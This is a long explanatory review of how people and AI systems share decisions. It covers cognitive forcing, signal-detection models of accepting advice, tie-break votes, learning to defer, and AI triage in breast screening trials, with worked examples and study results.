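Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to reason before they can accept an easy answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Human-first and on-request advice are both forms of cognitive forcing.

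Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps, with a short explanation, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the first design, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise. In the second they clicked a button to see it, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. For comparison, ordinary advice appeared at once.

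| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Ordinary advice | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success rate on the meals the AI got wrong, though they still did much worse on these than people without an AI. It barely changed their overall success rate. Judging from the figures, on the meals the AI got right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with ordinary advice. The AI was right on three meals out of four, so each percentage point lost on those meals cancelled three points gained on the meals it got wrong.

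People also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to give the lowest ratings for liking and trust to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, only those who scored high gained significantly from forcing on the full task of finding both the ingredient and its best replacement, though both groups gained on the easier half, finding the ingredient.

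Later results are mixed, and forcing designs add effort more reliably than they improve accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which studies defences against manipulative chatbots, reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Chappidi and colleagues cite work in which forcing made over-reliance worse. The benefit is uncertain even without an AI. In O'Sullivan and Schofield's *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019), a debiasing exercise did not improve physicians' diagnoses, although the physicians believed it had helped.

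### A model of accepting and rejecting advice

A forcing design can make people more careful about wrong advice or merely more reluctant to take any advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues separate these effects using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is right advice and the noise is wrong advice.

Let h be the probability that the person is right alone and m the probability that the AI is right, with independent errors. Let R be the rate at which people accept right advice that contradicts their own answer, and F the rate at which they accept wrong advice that contradicts it. On a yes-or-no question, assuming that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, the final answer is right in three cases:

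- The person and the AI are both right, with probability hm.
- The person is right, the AI is wrong and the person rejects the advice, with probability h(1−m)(1−F).
- The person is wrong, the AI is right and the person accepts the advice, with probability (1−h)mR.

The person's final accuracy is hm + h(1−m)(1−F) + (1−h)mR. For example, a person might be right 75% of the time (h) and an AI 80% of the time (m). If the person accepts 34% of right advice (R) and 20% of wrong advice (F), accuracy is 0.600 + 0.120 + 0.068 = 0.788, which is better than the person alone and slightly worse than the AI alone. The tie-break vote would reach 0.863 with the same accuracies.

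Rearranging the formula shows what good use of advice requires. Advice improves on the person alone when

R/F > (h/(1−h)) / (m/(1−m)),

which is the person's odds of being right divided by the AI's. In the example this is 3/4, so even someone who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would gain, because the AI is the better judge. Beating the AI is harder. It requires

(1−F)/(1−R) > (m/(1−m)) / (h/(1−h)),

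meaning that the person must reject wrong advice 1.33 times as often as right advice. The person in the example rejects 80% of wrong advice and 66% of right advice, a ratio of 1.21, and so falls short of complementarity.

R and F reflect two separate habits. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Response bias is a general readiness or reluctance to accept advice, whatever its quality. The standard measures are

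discrimination: d′ = z(R) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(R) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice has a discrimination of 2 and no bias. Someone who accepts 84% of both has no discrimination at all and a bias of −1, which means that they lean towards accepting.

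*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that either habit can produce the same gain in accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show which one a design has improved. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad and always accepts the advice of a good AI will be as accurate as the AI, but will contribute nothing and be helpless when the AI gets worse.

### Advice compared with the tie-break vote

Berger and colleagues compared the two protocols on ten published datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer (two datasets) and lesions found in colonoscopy (two), spotting deepfake videos, fake hotel reviews and false headlines, sorting beer and book reviews into positive and negative, and predicting rearrest. They assembled the votes afterwards from answers that people had given without AI help, as in their study of six datasets.

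The tie-break vote was more accurate than advice in all ten comparisons. The gain ranged from 0.2 percentage points for beer reviews to 6.6 for fake hotel reviews, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

The difference arises when the person and the AI disagree. They disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in most of those. People who received advice adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. For independent tie-breakers, these rates were 71% and 47%. In 1,000 cases, the AI would be right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in 130, so these rates give the following numbers of right answers.

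| Who settles the dispute | AI right (210) | AI wrong (130) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, never changing their answer | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| First person, after seeing the AI's answer | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| Independent tie-breaker | 149 | 61 | 210 |
| Always the AI | 210 | 0 | 210 |

In 1,000 cases, the vote gives the right answer in 78 more of the disputes where the AI is right, and the wrong answer in 43 more of those where the AI is wrong. The net gain is 35 cases, or 3.5 percentage points, which is close to the pooled estimate, calculated separately over all cases.

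Berger and colleagues blame the result on both poor discrimination and too little use of advice. The pooled rates point mainly to the second. The formulas above give a discrimination of 0.43 for people who received advice and 0.48 for tie-breakers, with response biases of +0.63 and −0.31 respectively. Tie-breakers were hardly better at telling when the AI was right, but they had no first answer to defend. Similarly, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review in which under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

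The balance between the two causes varies by task. In the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so accepting more advice would have been enough to close the gap with the vote. In the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's response bias was already close to neutral there, and only much better discrimination would have helped.

The table also shows that always siding with the AI would have settled as many disputes correctly as the vote did. That strategy depends on the AI being accurate, which people may not know in advance. For the headlines, the AI was ChatGPT 3.5, which was right only 52% of the time when the researchers counted its "unsure" answers as errors. People can use the vote without estimating the AI's accuracy, which is an advantage when an organisation is trying out a new system.

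The comparison is not quite fair to advice. It mixes protocols, since some datasets used human-first advice and others showed the AI's answer from the start. Also, in four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so nobody knows what those with advice would have answered alone. Berger and colleagues used the difference between the groups to infer how often these people accepted advice.

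The other reason is that the vote takes more effort, since it needs a second person for every dispute and advice never does. With a third of cases disputed, the vote needs about 330 extra human judgements per 1,000 cases and yields about 45 more right answers, or one for every seven extra judgements. People who receive advice also spend some effort on reconsidering, but less than a second person spends on a fresh reading. The study did not compare the two methods at equal effort, which would mean giving the advice protocol a second reader too, perhaps one who sees the disputed cases together with the AI's answer.

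### Explanations as an aid

Explanations of the AI's answer are meant to help people tell when it is right. Four of the ten datasets included a total of 16 conditions with explanations, covering another 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The vote was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 conditions, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

In three of the 11 conditions where the vote did better, people saw highlighted words or similar examples but not the AI's answer, so these hardly count as advice. Without those three, the vote did better in eight of 13 conditions. The results for dermatologists are the most relevant to practice. Explanations did not improve their accuracy over plain advice, while the vote was about three points better.

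The vote's three losses to advice all came from the fake hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than a coin flip. A tie-breaker who is guessing helps little, so with people at 51% accuracy and the AI at 87%, the formula for the vote gives only about 70%. The largest loss, six points, came when the screen showed the AI's accuracy. In the main comparison, the vote beat advice on the same reviews by 6.6 points, so stating the AI's accuracy may help weak judges more than any explanation of its reasoning.

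Across the datasets, explanations did not consistently improve discrimination. Similarly, a meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that AI help improved performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's answer did not improve it further. Explanations can make people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong.

Explanations seem to help when checking an answer takes less effort than working it out. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. If an AI outlines a shadow on a scan, for instance, the radiologist can see that the shadow exists, but the outline doesn't make it easier to tell whether it is cancer. A step-by-step argument is easier to check because the reader can look for the step that fails. This may be why *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*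 (2026) found that explanations written by a language model were the most effective support for logical reasoning in words, but not for every task.

### When advice beats the vote

In the model, if a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice at the same rate, and errors are independent, advice beats a vote with a tie-breaker once that rate exceeds h, the tie-breaker's accuracy. This requires a discrimination of only about 0.5 when people are right 60% of the time, but about 2.6 when they are right 90% of the time, far above the pooled value of 0.43. Advice therefore competes best on tasks that people find hard, as long as the AI does better than they do. In practice the required rate is somewhat lower, because real tie-breakers tend to share the AI's mistakes.

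Advice is also the better choice when the second person, who breaks ties in a vote, is weak. Berger and colleagues divided people into three groups by their accuracy without AI. The vote did between 1.0 and 3.3 points worse than advice when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, but between 5.6 and 17 points better when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third. In the latter case, the least accurate first readers gained most. An organisation with few experts should therefore have them settle disputes and leave the first reading to others.

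For many decisions, no second person is available. The choice is then among the variants of advice, and the main question is whether the person or the AI should go first.

### The order of judging in medicine

The strongest case for human-first advice comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025). Physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. Those who saw the AI's advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who saw it together with the clinical information, then those without advice. The human-first physicians worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, so in this experiment the order did more than make people cautious.

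The benefit may depend on how hard the case is. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists (specialists in rehabilitation) diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, either before or after seeing the AI's advice. Diagnosing first helped on cases of medium difficulty but could lower accuracy on difficult ones. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, because an expert who has committed to a diagnosis may take a machine's contradiction as a challenge to their authority. Seeing the AI's advice first provoked less resistance but risked over-reliance on the AI in simple cases.

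Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, found little difference in accuracy between doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and doctors who saw it from the start. Their system, PULSE, combines a language model with a search of the medical literature. On 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, its first-choice diagnosis was right 57% of the time, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then revised their answers after seeing PULSE's. Three other junior specialists and three residents had its output from the start. Individual accuracy with PULSE was 48% to 56% in the first group and 45% to 62% in the second.

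Unlike the veterinary radiologists, the human-first doctors ended up closer to the AI than the AI-first group did. Their answers had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.88 with PULSE's, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the AI-first group. The human-first doctors also corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, while the radiologists had reconsidered almost nothing. PULSE was much more accurate than these doctors, so they had good reason to switch to its answers. However, the groups were tiny and differed in seniority, and the doctors weren't randomly assigned, so the difference may reflect who was in each group.

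*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its own diagnoses and next steps, and could then compare them with the physician's, point out disagreements and answer questions. Graders scored the answers out of 19 points without knowing which group each came from.

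| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten. AI-first physicians scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant. Human-first physicians still gained from the advice, as their scores on these decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. They took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for AI-first physicians, but the difference was not significant. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), presents the findings as hypotheses for later studies, since written cases leave out the work of questioning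 and examining a patient.

The signal-detection model reconciles some of these results. Seeing the AI's answer first tends to make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. This helps when the AI is clearly the better judge, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, and hurts when the person is. Answering first themselves tends to make people accept less advice, and helps when it also makes them think harder about the advice, as it did for the physicians who thought aloud. It may have done so little for the veterinary radiologists partly because they saw only scores and flags, with no reasoning to engage with.

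In the trial, the AI was also anchored by the physicians' answers. In the human-first arm, physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it seems not to have done so. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of its analyses with physicians' initial diagnoses. The system's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it had not. A human-first protocol with a language model should therefore have the model record its answer before it receives the physician's, because a second opinion that repeats the first adds little.

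## Delegation: sending each case to the person or to the AI

Under delegation, either the person or the AI decides each case alone. Unlike in the tie-break vote, no second answer can catch a mistake, so any gain has to come from choosing the right judge for each case. A rule, the AI or a person can make that choice.

A rule divides the cases in advance. A hospital might let the AI clear the chest scans of adults under 40 who have no symptoms, and give all other scans to a radiologist. Staff can easily explain and check such a rule, but it sorts cases only by the features that somebody thought to include. Some rules give the AI every case of one kind. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people for diabetic eye disease, with no specialist reading the images afterwards. The system identified 87.2%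 of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not (its specificity).

When the AI delegates, it assesses every case and passes the ones it is likely to get wrong to a person. It can pick up warning signs that nobody listed, such as the blur from one ageing scanner, but it has to estimate accurately how likely it is to be wrong. When a person delegates, they hand over a case before seeing the AI's answer, so they rely on a general impression of what the AI does well.

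### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training an AI on past cases to choose whether it or a person should decide each new one. It developed from rejection learning, in which a model declines the cases it is unsure about. Declining a case helps only if the person who receives it does better than the model, so the model also has to predict how well the person would do. In *Learning to Collaborate*, Jie (2025) traces this added prediction to a 2018 method by Madras and colleagues.

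For the chest scans, the procedure would be:

1. The hospital collects past scans, each with the true diagnosis and the answer that a radiologist gave.
2. For a new scan, the model estimates the probability m that its own answer is right and the probability h that the radiologist's would be.
3. If h − c is greater than m, the model passes the scan to the radiologist. Otherwise it keeps the scan, and its answer is final.

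Here c is the maximum number of extra errors the hospital would accept to save one human reading. Setting c at 0.05 means that the hospital would use up to 20 human readings to avoid one error.

Training looks for the model and the passing rule that together minimise the average cost over N past cases:

(1/N) × Σ [(1 − r)·e + r·(d + c)]

For each case, r is 1 if the model passes the case to the radiologist and 0 if it keeps it, e is 1 if the model's answer is wrong, and d is 1 if the radiologist's answer is wrong. The loss is therefore e for a case the model keeps, and d plus a penalty for the radiologist's reading for a case it passes on.

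Suppose 1,000 scans fall into three types.

| Type of scan | Scans | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | 600 | 98% | 96% |
| Faint shadow | 300 | 80% | 84% |
| Scars from an old illness | 100 | 60% | 85% |

The AI should read the images of clear lungs and pass those of scarred lungs to the radiologist. Whether it should also pass on images with faint shadows depends on the cost of a radiologist's reading, because the radiologist's advantage on them is only four points.

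| Arrangement | Right answers | Human readings | Errors + 0.05 × readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 888 | 0 | 112 |
| Radiologist alone | 913 | 1,000 | 137 |
| AI passes on shadows and scars | 925 | 400 | 95 |
| AI passes on scars only | 913 | 100 | 92 |

If readings cost nothing, the third arrangement is best. At a cost of 0.05 per reading, the fourth is best. It gets as many scans right as the radiologist would alone, but uses a tenth of the readings.

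The formula does not count the model's errors on scans it passes on, so training can lower its accuracy on those scans to raise it on others. If the AI dropped from 60% to 40% on scars but rose from 80% to 84% on shadows, it would do worse alone, with 880 right answers instead of 888, but the total in the fourth arrangement would rise from 913 to 925. In a 2021 paper that Jie cites, Bansal and colleagues argued that the most accurate AI is not necessarily the best teammate.

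The cost formula is hard to minimise directly, because it changes in jumps as answers flip between right and wrong. Mozannar and Sontag found a smooth substitute in 2020, treating "pass it on" as one more answer beside the medical ones. The model divides a total share of 1 among all the answers, and training minimises

−ln(share of the true answer) − ln(share of "pass it on"), with the second term counted only when the person was right.

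With enough data and a flexible enough model, a diagnosis with probability p ends up with a share of p/(1 + h), and "pass it on" with h/(1 + h). The largest share therefore goes to "pass it on" exactly when the person is likelier to be right than the model's best answer. (This is the version in which a reading costs nothing.)

The method can choose well and still give poor estimates of the person's accuracy. If s is the share of "pass it on", the estimate of h is s/(1 − s), so an imperfectly trained model that outputs a share of 0.6 gives the person a 150% chance of being right. Verma and Nalisnick pointed out in 2022 that these estimates are not calibrated, and proposed training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each option, which yields calibrated estimates.

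Jie's own method weights the answers of several people and models instead of picking one, and changes the weights from case to case. The system learns a list of numbers describing the abilities of each person and model. Working out whose answer should count most can be much easier than making the decision itself. If one expert knows plants and another knows animals, for example, the system only has to tell a plant from an animal.

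### What the method needs and how it fails

Learning where to send each case requires a record of what people answered unaided. A hospital that stores only final diagnoses cannot fill in the radiologist's column in the example. There must also be enough past cases of each type. A hundred scans would reveal the 25-point gap on scarred lungs, but the four-point gap on faint shadows reaches twice its standard error only with about 740 (if the two judges' errors are independent). With fewer, the model may learn to hand over the wrong scans.

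The second requirement is a trustworthy confidence score. If the AI in the example were 95% confident about scarred lungs, it would keep all those cases, and the total would fall back to 888. Reported confidence can be unreliable in practice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, an experiment from May 2026, when quiz players and AI agents disagreed, using the agents' reported confidence to pick the right answer did little better than chance.

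The third requirement is that conditions stay the same. Suppose a new scanner cuts the AI's accuracy on clear lungs from 98% to 90%. The total drops from 913 to 865, well below the total for the radiologist alone, and no radiologist sees the scans the AI now gets wrong. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model, already used in hospitals, that separated sick from healthy patients poorly when outside researchers tested it, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed the problem.

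A hospital can guard against this by sending a random sample of the AI's cases to a radiologist, but a small sample is slow to reveal a change. If a radiologist checks 5% of clear scans, that is 30 of every 1,000 scans overall. The expected number of AI errors among those 30 would rise from 0.6 to 3, so the hospital might need several thousand scans to be sure that something had changed.

Delegation also changes the work left for people. The radiologist was 85% accurate on scarred lungs when these made up one scan in ten. Once the radiologist reads only scarred lungs, they have no easy cases as a break and no ordinary lungs for comparison, and they know that every scan is of a kind the AI often gets wrong. If their accuracy on these scans fell to 60%, delegation would do no better than the AI alone. Past records cannot show this effect, because they come from the old mix of cases.

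### Breast screening in Sweden and Germany

Breast screening is the largest real-world test of sorting cases by AI. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer. Researchers first tested delegation on past mammograms, using an AI that cleared the scans it was confident were normal and referred uncertain ones to a radiologist. *Radiologists and AI*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that this arrangement had a sensitivity of 89.8%, compared with 84.6% for the AI alone and 87.2% for the average radiologist. Its specificity was 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for the AI and 93.4% for the radiologist.

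The two big studies in working clinics used AI more cautiously, and it never settled a case alone. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used it to decide whether one or two radiologists read a scan. A German study by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, used it to tag scans and raise alerts.

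| Study | AI's rating | Share of scans | Who read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Risk score 1 to 9 | 92.1% | One radiologist |
| MASAI | Risk score 10 | 7.2% | Two radiologists |
| MASAI | No score | 0.7% | Two radiologists |
| German study | "Normal" tag | 59.4% | Two radiologists |
| German study | No tag | 39.1% | Two radiologists |
| German study | Highly suspicious | 1.5% | Two radiologists, with an alert if a reader using the AI software saw nothing wrong |

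MASAI combined this sorting with advice. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and for scores of 8 and above they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after reading the scan themselves. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The table below combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results in *The Lancet* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Their number comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

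| MASAI | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists clearly had less work, doing 44% fewer readings, about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07. The extra sorting did not lead to many more false alarms, partly because radiologists overruled the AI. They were told to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them.

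The university announced "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers with AI support, but that reduction could be chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported rate was no more than 20% higher than the comparison rate. It met that target, with a ratio of 0.88 between the two rates and a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue. If most would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Many must therefore be cancers that a later screening would have found, or that would never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues find it reassuring that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. Sánchez notes that none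 of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of delegation from that of advice. Removing the second reader is unlikely to explain why radiologists found more cancers, so the AI's marks and scores probably account for the extra detections, and the sorting for the saved work. The designers also meant the visible score to make readers more reluctant to recall women at low risk and more alert with women at high risk. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to use AI-supported screening.

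The German study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. It was not randomised, since radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI software. After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the control group, and 37.4 recalls per 1,000, against 38.3. Without the adjustment, recalls were higher in the AI group (44.5 against 38.4) and the difference in cancers was smaller (6.4 against 6.0). Some radiologists had used the software mainly for scans tagged normal and switched to another viewer for the rest, so the unadjusted groups were not comparable. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods of adjustment, but a randomised trial would be firmer evidence. Vara, the company that makes the software, took part in the study.

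The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Among the 154,891 scans tagged normal in the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues used these numbers to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, which would have been true delegation to the AI. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. Reading time would have fallen less than the number of readings, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on others. By these figures, the scans tagged normal were 59% of the total but took about 46% of the reading time.

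The count of 20 missed cancers may be too low. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 scans that the AI rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. Radiologists may have looked less closely at scans tagged normal, though the numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways. Even at the higher rate, the AI would have rated as normal the scans of about 36 women with a detectable cancer, far fewer than the 204 diagnoses that followed an alert.

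Other programmes are testing how much of the reading to delegate to AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 past Norwegian examinations, in which sorting by AI could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In November 2026 the English health service began inviting women to a trial of nearly 700,000 participants. The trial aims to find out whether most scans need only one specialist, and a specialist will still see every scan (NHS England, *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*). It will also compare two orders of judging, with the AI grading scans before the specialists in one group and examining them afterwards in the other (NDTV, *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*).

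### When people delegate to AI agents

People who delegate have to judge an AI's reliability for themselves. *AI, Take the Wheel* put 23 experienced quiz players into teams with AI agents for 24 matches. Nicknames hid which models the agents used, and teams knew nothing about the agents at first. In the delegation phase, a moderator read out clues that grew easier, and any person or agent could interrupt with an answer. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong one could lose the team five and barred the whole team from that question. A team could mute an agent to stop it from answering for the rest of the game. Otherwise, the agent could answer without anyone checking first.

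Muting was worthwhile because 29.4% of the agents' interruptions were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the people's. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have with their agents always on. Teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, but their timing was poor. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the agent had already lost the team points. The other 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions out of 20. An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of muting, so teams were learning, but they lost points in the process. Teams also could not mute an agent for music questions and keep it on for military history, and the researchers recommend controls that work by topic.

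In the experiment's other phase, teams received human-first advice from two AI agents. When both agents gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. When the agents disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right.

Agreement could also mislead teams. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time, compared with 1.7% overall. Teams did worse when one agent shared their mistake, failing to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. These results matter for delegation because a designer might let two agents decide any case on which they agree. Many of the quiz agents used the same few language models, so their errors were probably correlated.

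The full teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly in this phase, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of their two agents' answers. The question writers deliberately chose topics on which people and AI fail differently, which favours teams. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025.

### When the AI runs the task and calls on the person

An AI can also keep control of a task and delegate parts of it to a person. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the language model GPT-4o calls on a person much as an AI agent calls on a database or a calculator. They were responding to a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combining people with AI tended to help when people were the better judges and to hurt when the AI was better. Tang and colleagues suspect that part of the loss comes from leaving people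 to coordinate the work.

Before the task, each person fills in a questionnaire about their abilities, the information they hold (such as personal preferences) and the decisions they want to approve. The AI breaks the task into steps and asks for help when a step needs one of these. When planning a trip, it might find valid flights and hotels by itself but ask whether the traveller would rather save money or be comfortable. Unlike learning to defer, this method needs no record of the person's accuracy, since only the traveller can say what they prefer.

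The experiment had 32 participants. Half planned trips within a budget and other constraints, and half wrote story outlines. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with this system and one with an ordinary chat in which they led the work and the AI used the same model and software tools. The order varied between participants.

| | AI calls on the person | Person leads the AI |
|---|---|---|
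| Trip planning, accuracy | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story outline, score from a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Story outline, share of comparisons won with human raters | 61% | 37% |
| Mental effort, story outline | 70.6 | 87.9 |

Mental effort also seemed to fall in trip planning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants credited the gains to the system's step-by-step guidance and to having less to manage.

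The comparison leaves the cause uncertain. The system asked for help at chosen moments, but it also divided up the work and guided people through it, and an AI that only divided up the work and guided people might have done as well. The experiment had no AI-only condition, so it cannot show whether the person's answers improved the trip plans or merely did less harm than having the person lead. Some participants felt "carried along" by the guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding brief checkpoints where people can take back control.

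## Dialogue, deliberation and debate before a decision

A radiologist who receives a single piece of advice from an AI can accept or reject it but can't ask for the reasons. For example, the AI may call a shadow on a chest scan suspicious because it has grown, while the radiologist thinks it is a scar because the patient had pneumonia. If they share only their conclusions, neither learns the other's reason. Over several rounds of dialogue, they can exchange this information and revise their judgements, but a fluent AI also gets more chances to persuade the radiologist of a wrong answer.

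### Deliberation on the points of conflict

A person may accept part of an AI's reasoning and reject the rest. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a system that discusses each reason for a decision separately. The task was to predict whether a US university would admit an applicant to a graduate programme.

1. The person sets a slider for each of the applicant's attributes, such as grades or recommendation letters, to show how far it raises or lowers the chance of admission.
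2. The AI shows its own figure for each attribute beside the person's.
3. The AI points out where the figures differ and invites the person to give reasons or ask questions.
4. After each exchange, the person can change a figure, keep it or go on discussing. The AI can change its figure too.
5. The person makes the final prediction.

A language model (GPT-3.5) conducts the conversation, but the AI's figures and evidence come from a separate statistical model trained on synthetic applications. The AI revises its figure for an attribute by taking a weighted average:

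new figure = [(1 − U) × AI's figure + S × person's figure] / (1 − U + S)

Here U is the AI's uncertainty and S is the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 points to the chance of admission, and the person thinks they take away 5. If U is 0.5 and S is 0.8, the AI's new estimate is (6.5 − 4)/1.3, or about +2. If the person gives no argument, S is 0 and the estimate stays at +13.

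The weak point is S, because the language model scores each argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence. A well-worded but mistaken argument may therefore shift the AI as much as a sound objection. The data often can't show whether an argument is right. In a pilot, about a third of the 226 statements people made to the system rested on their own experience or beliefs.

In the experiment, 153 people who had got into US graduate programmes each judged four applicants. Some deliberated with the AI, some worked alone, and some received human-first advice with an explanation of how each attribute affected the AI's prediction. The accuracy figures in the second and third rows below follow from the reported rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

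| | Deliberation | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all cases | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 68% | 71% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 53% | 35% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |

People working alone scored between the two groups. Deliberation raised scores by 18 points when the AI was wrong and lowered them by about 3 when it was right. At those rates, deliberation would be worthwhile if the AI was right less than about 86% of the time, but the rates come from unusually hard cases. The model was right on 80% of its test set, but Ma and colleagues deliberately picked applicants on whom it was right about half the time. They consider deliberation best suited to cases that are hard for both people and the AI. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of rating every attribute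 before seeing the AI's view, a form of cognitive forcing that might have produced much of the gain.

### When exchanging estimates leads to agreement

A body of mathematics describes when repeated exchange must improve a judgement. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start from the same beliefs and then receive different information, their probabilities for an event must be equal once those probabilities are common knowledge (both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on). Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that the two can reach this point by announcing their estimates in turn, if there are finitely many possible states of the world. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that they come close to agreement within a number of rounds that doesn't depend on how complicated their information is.

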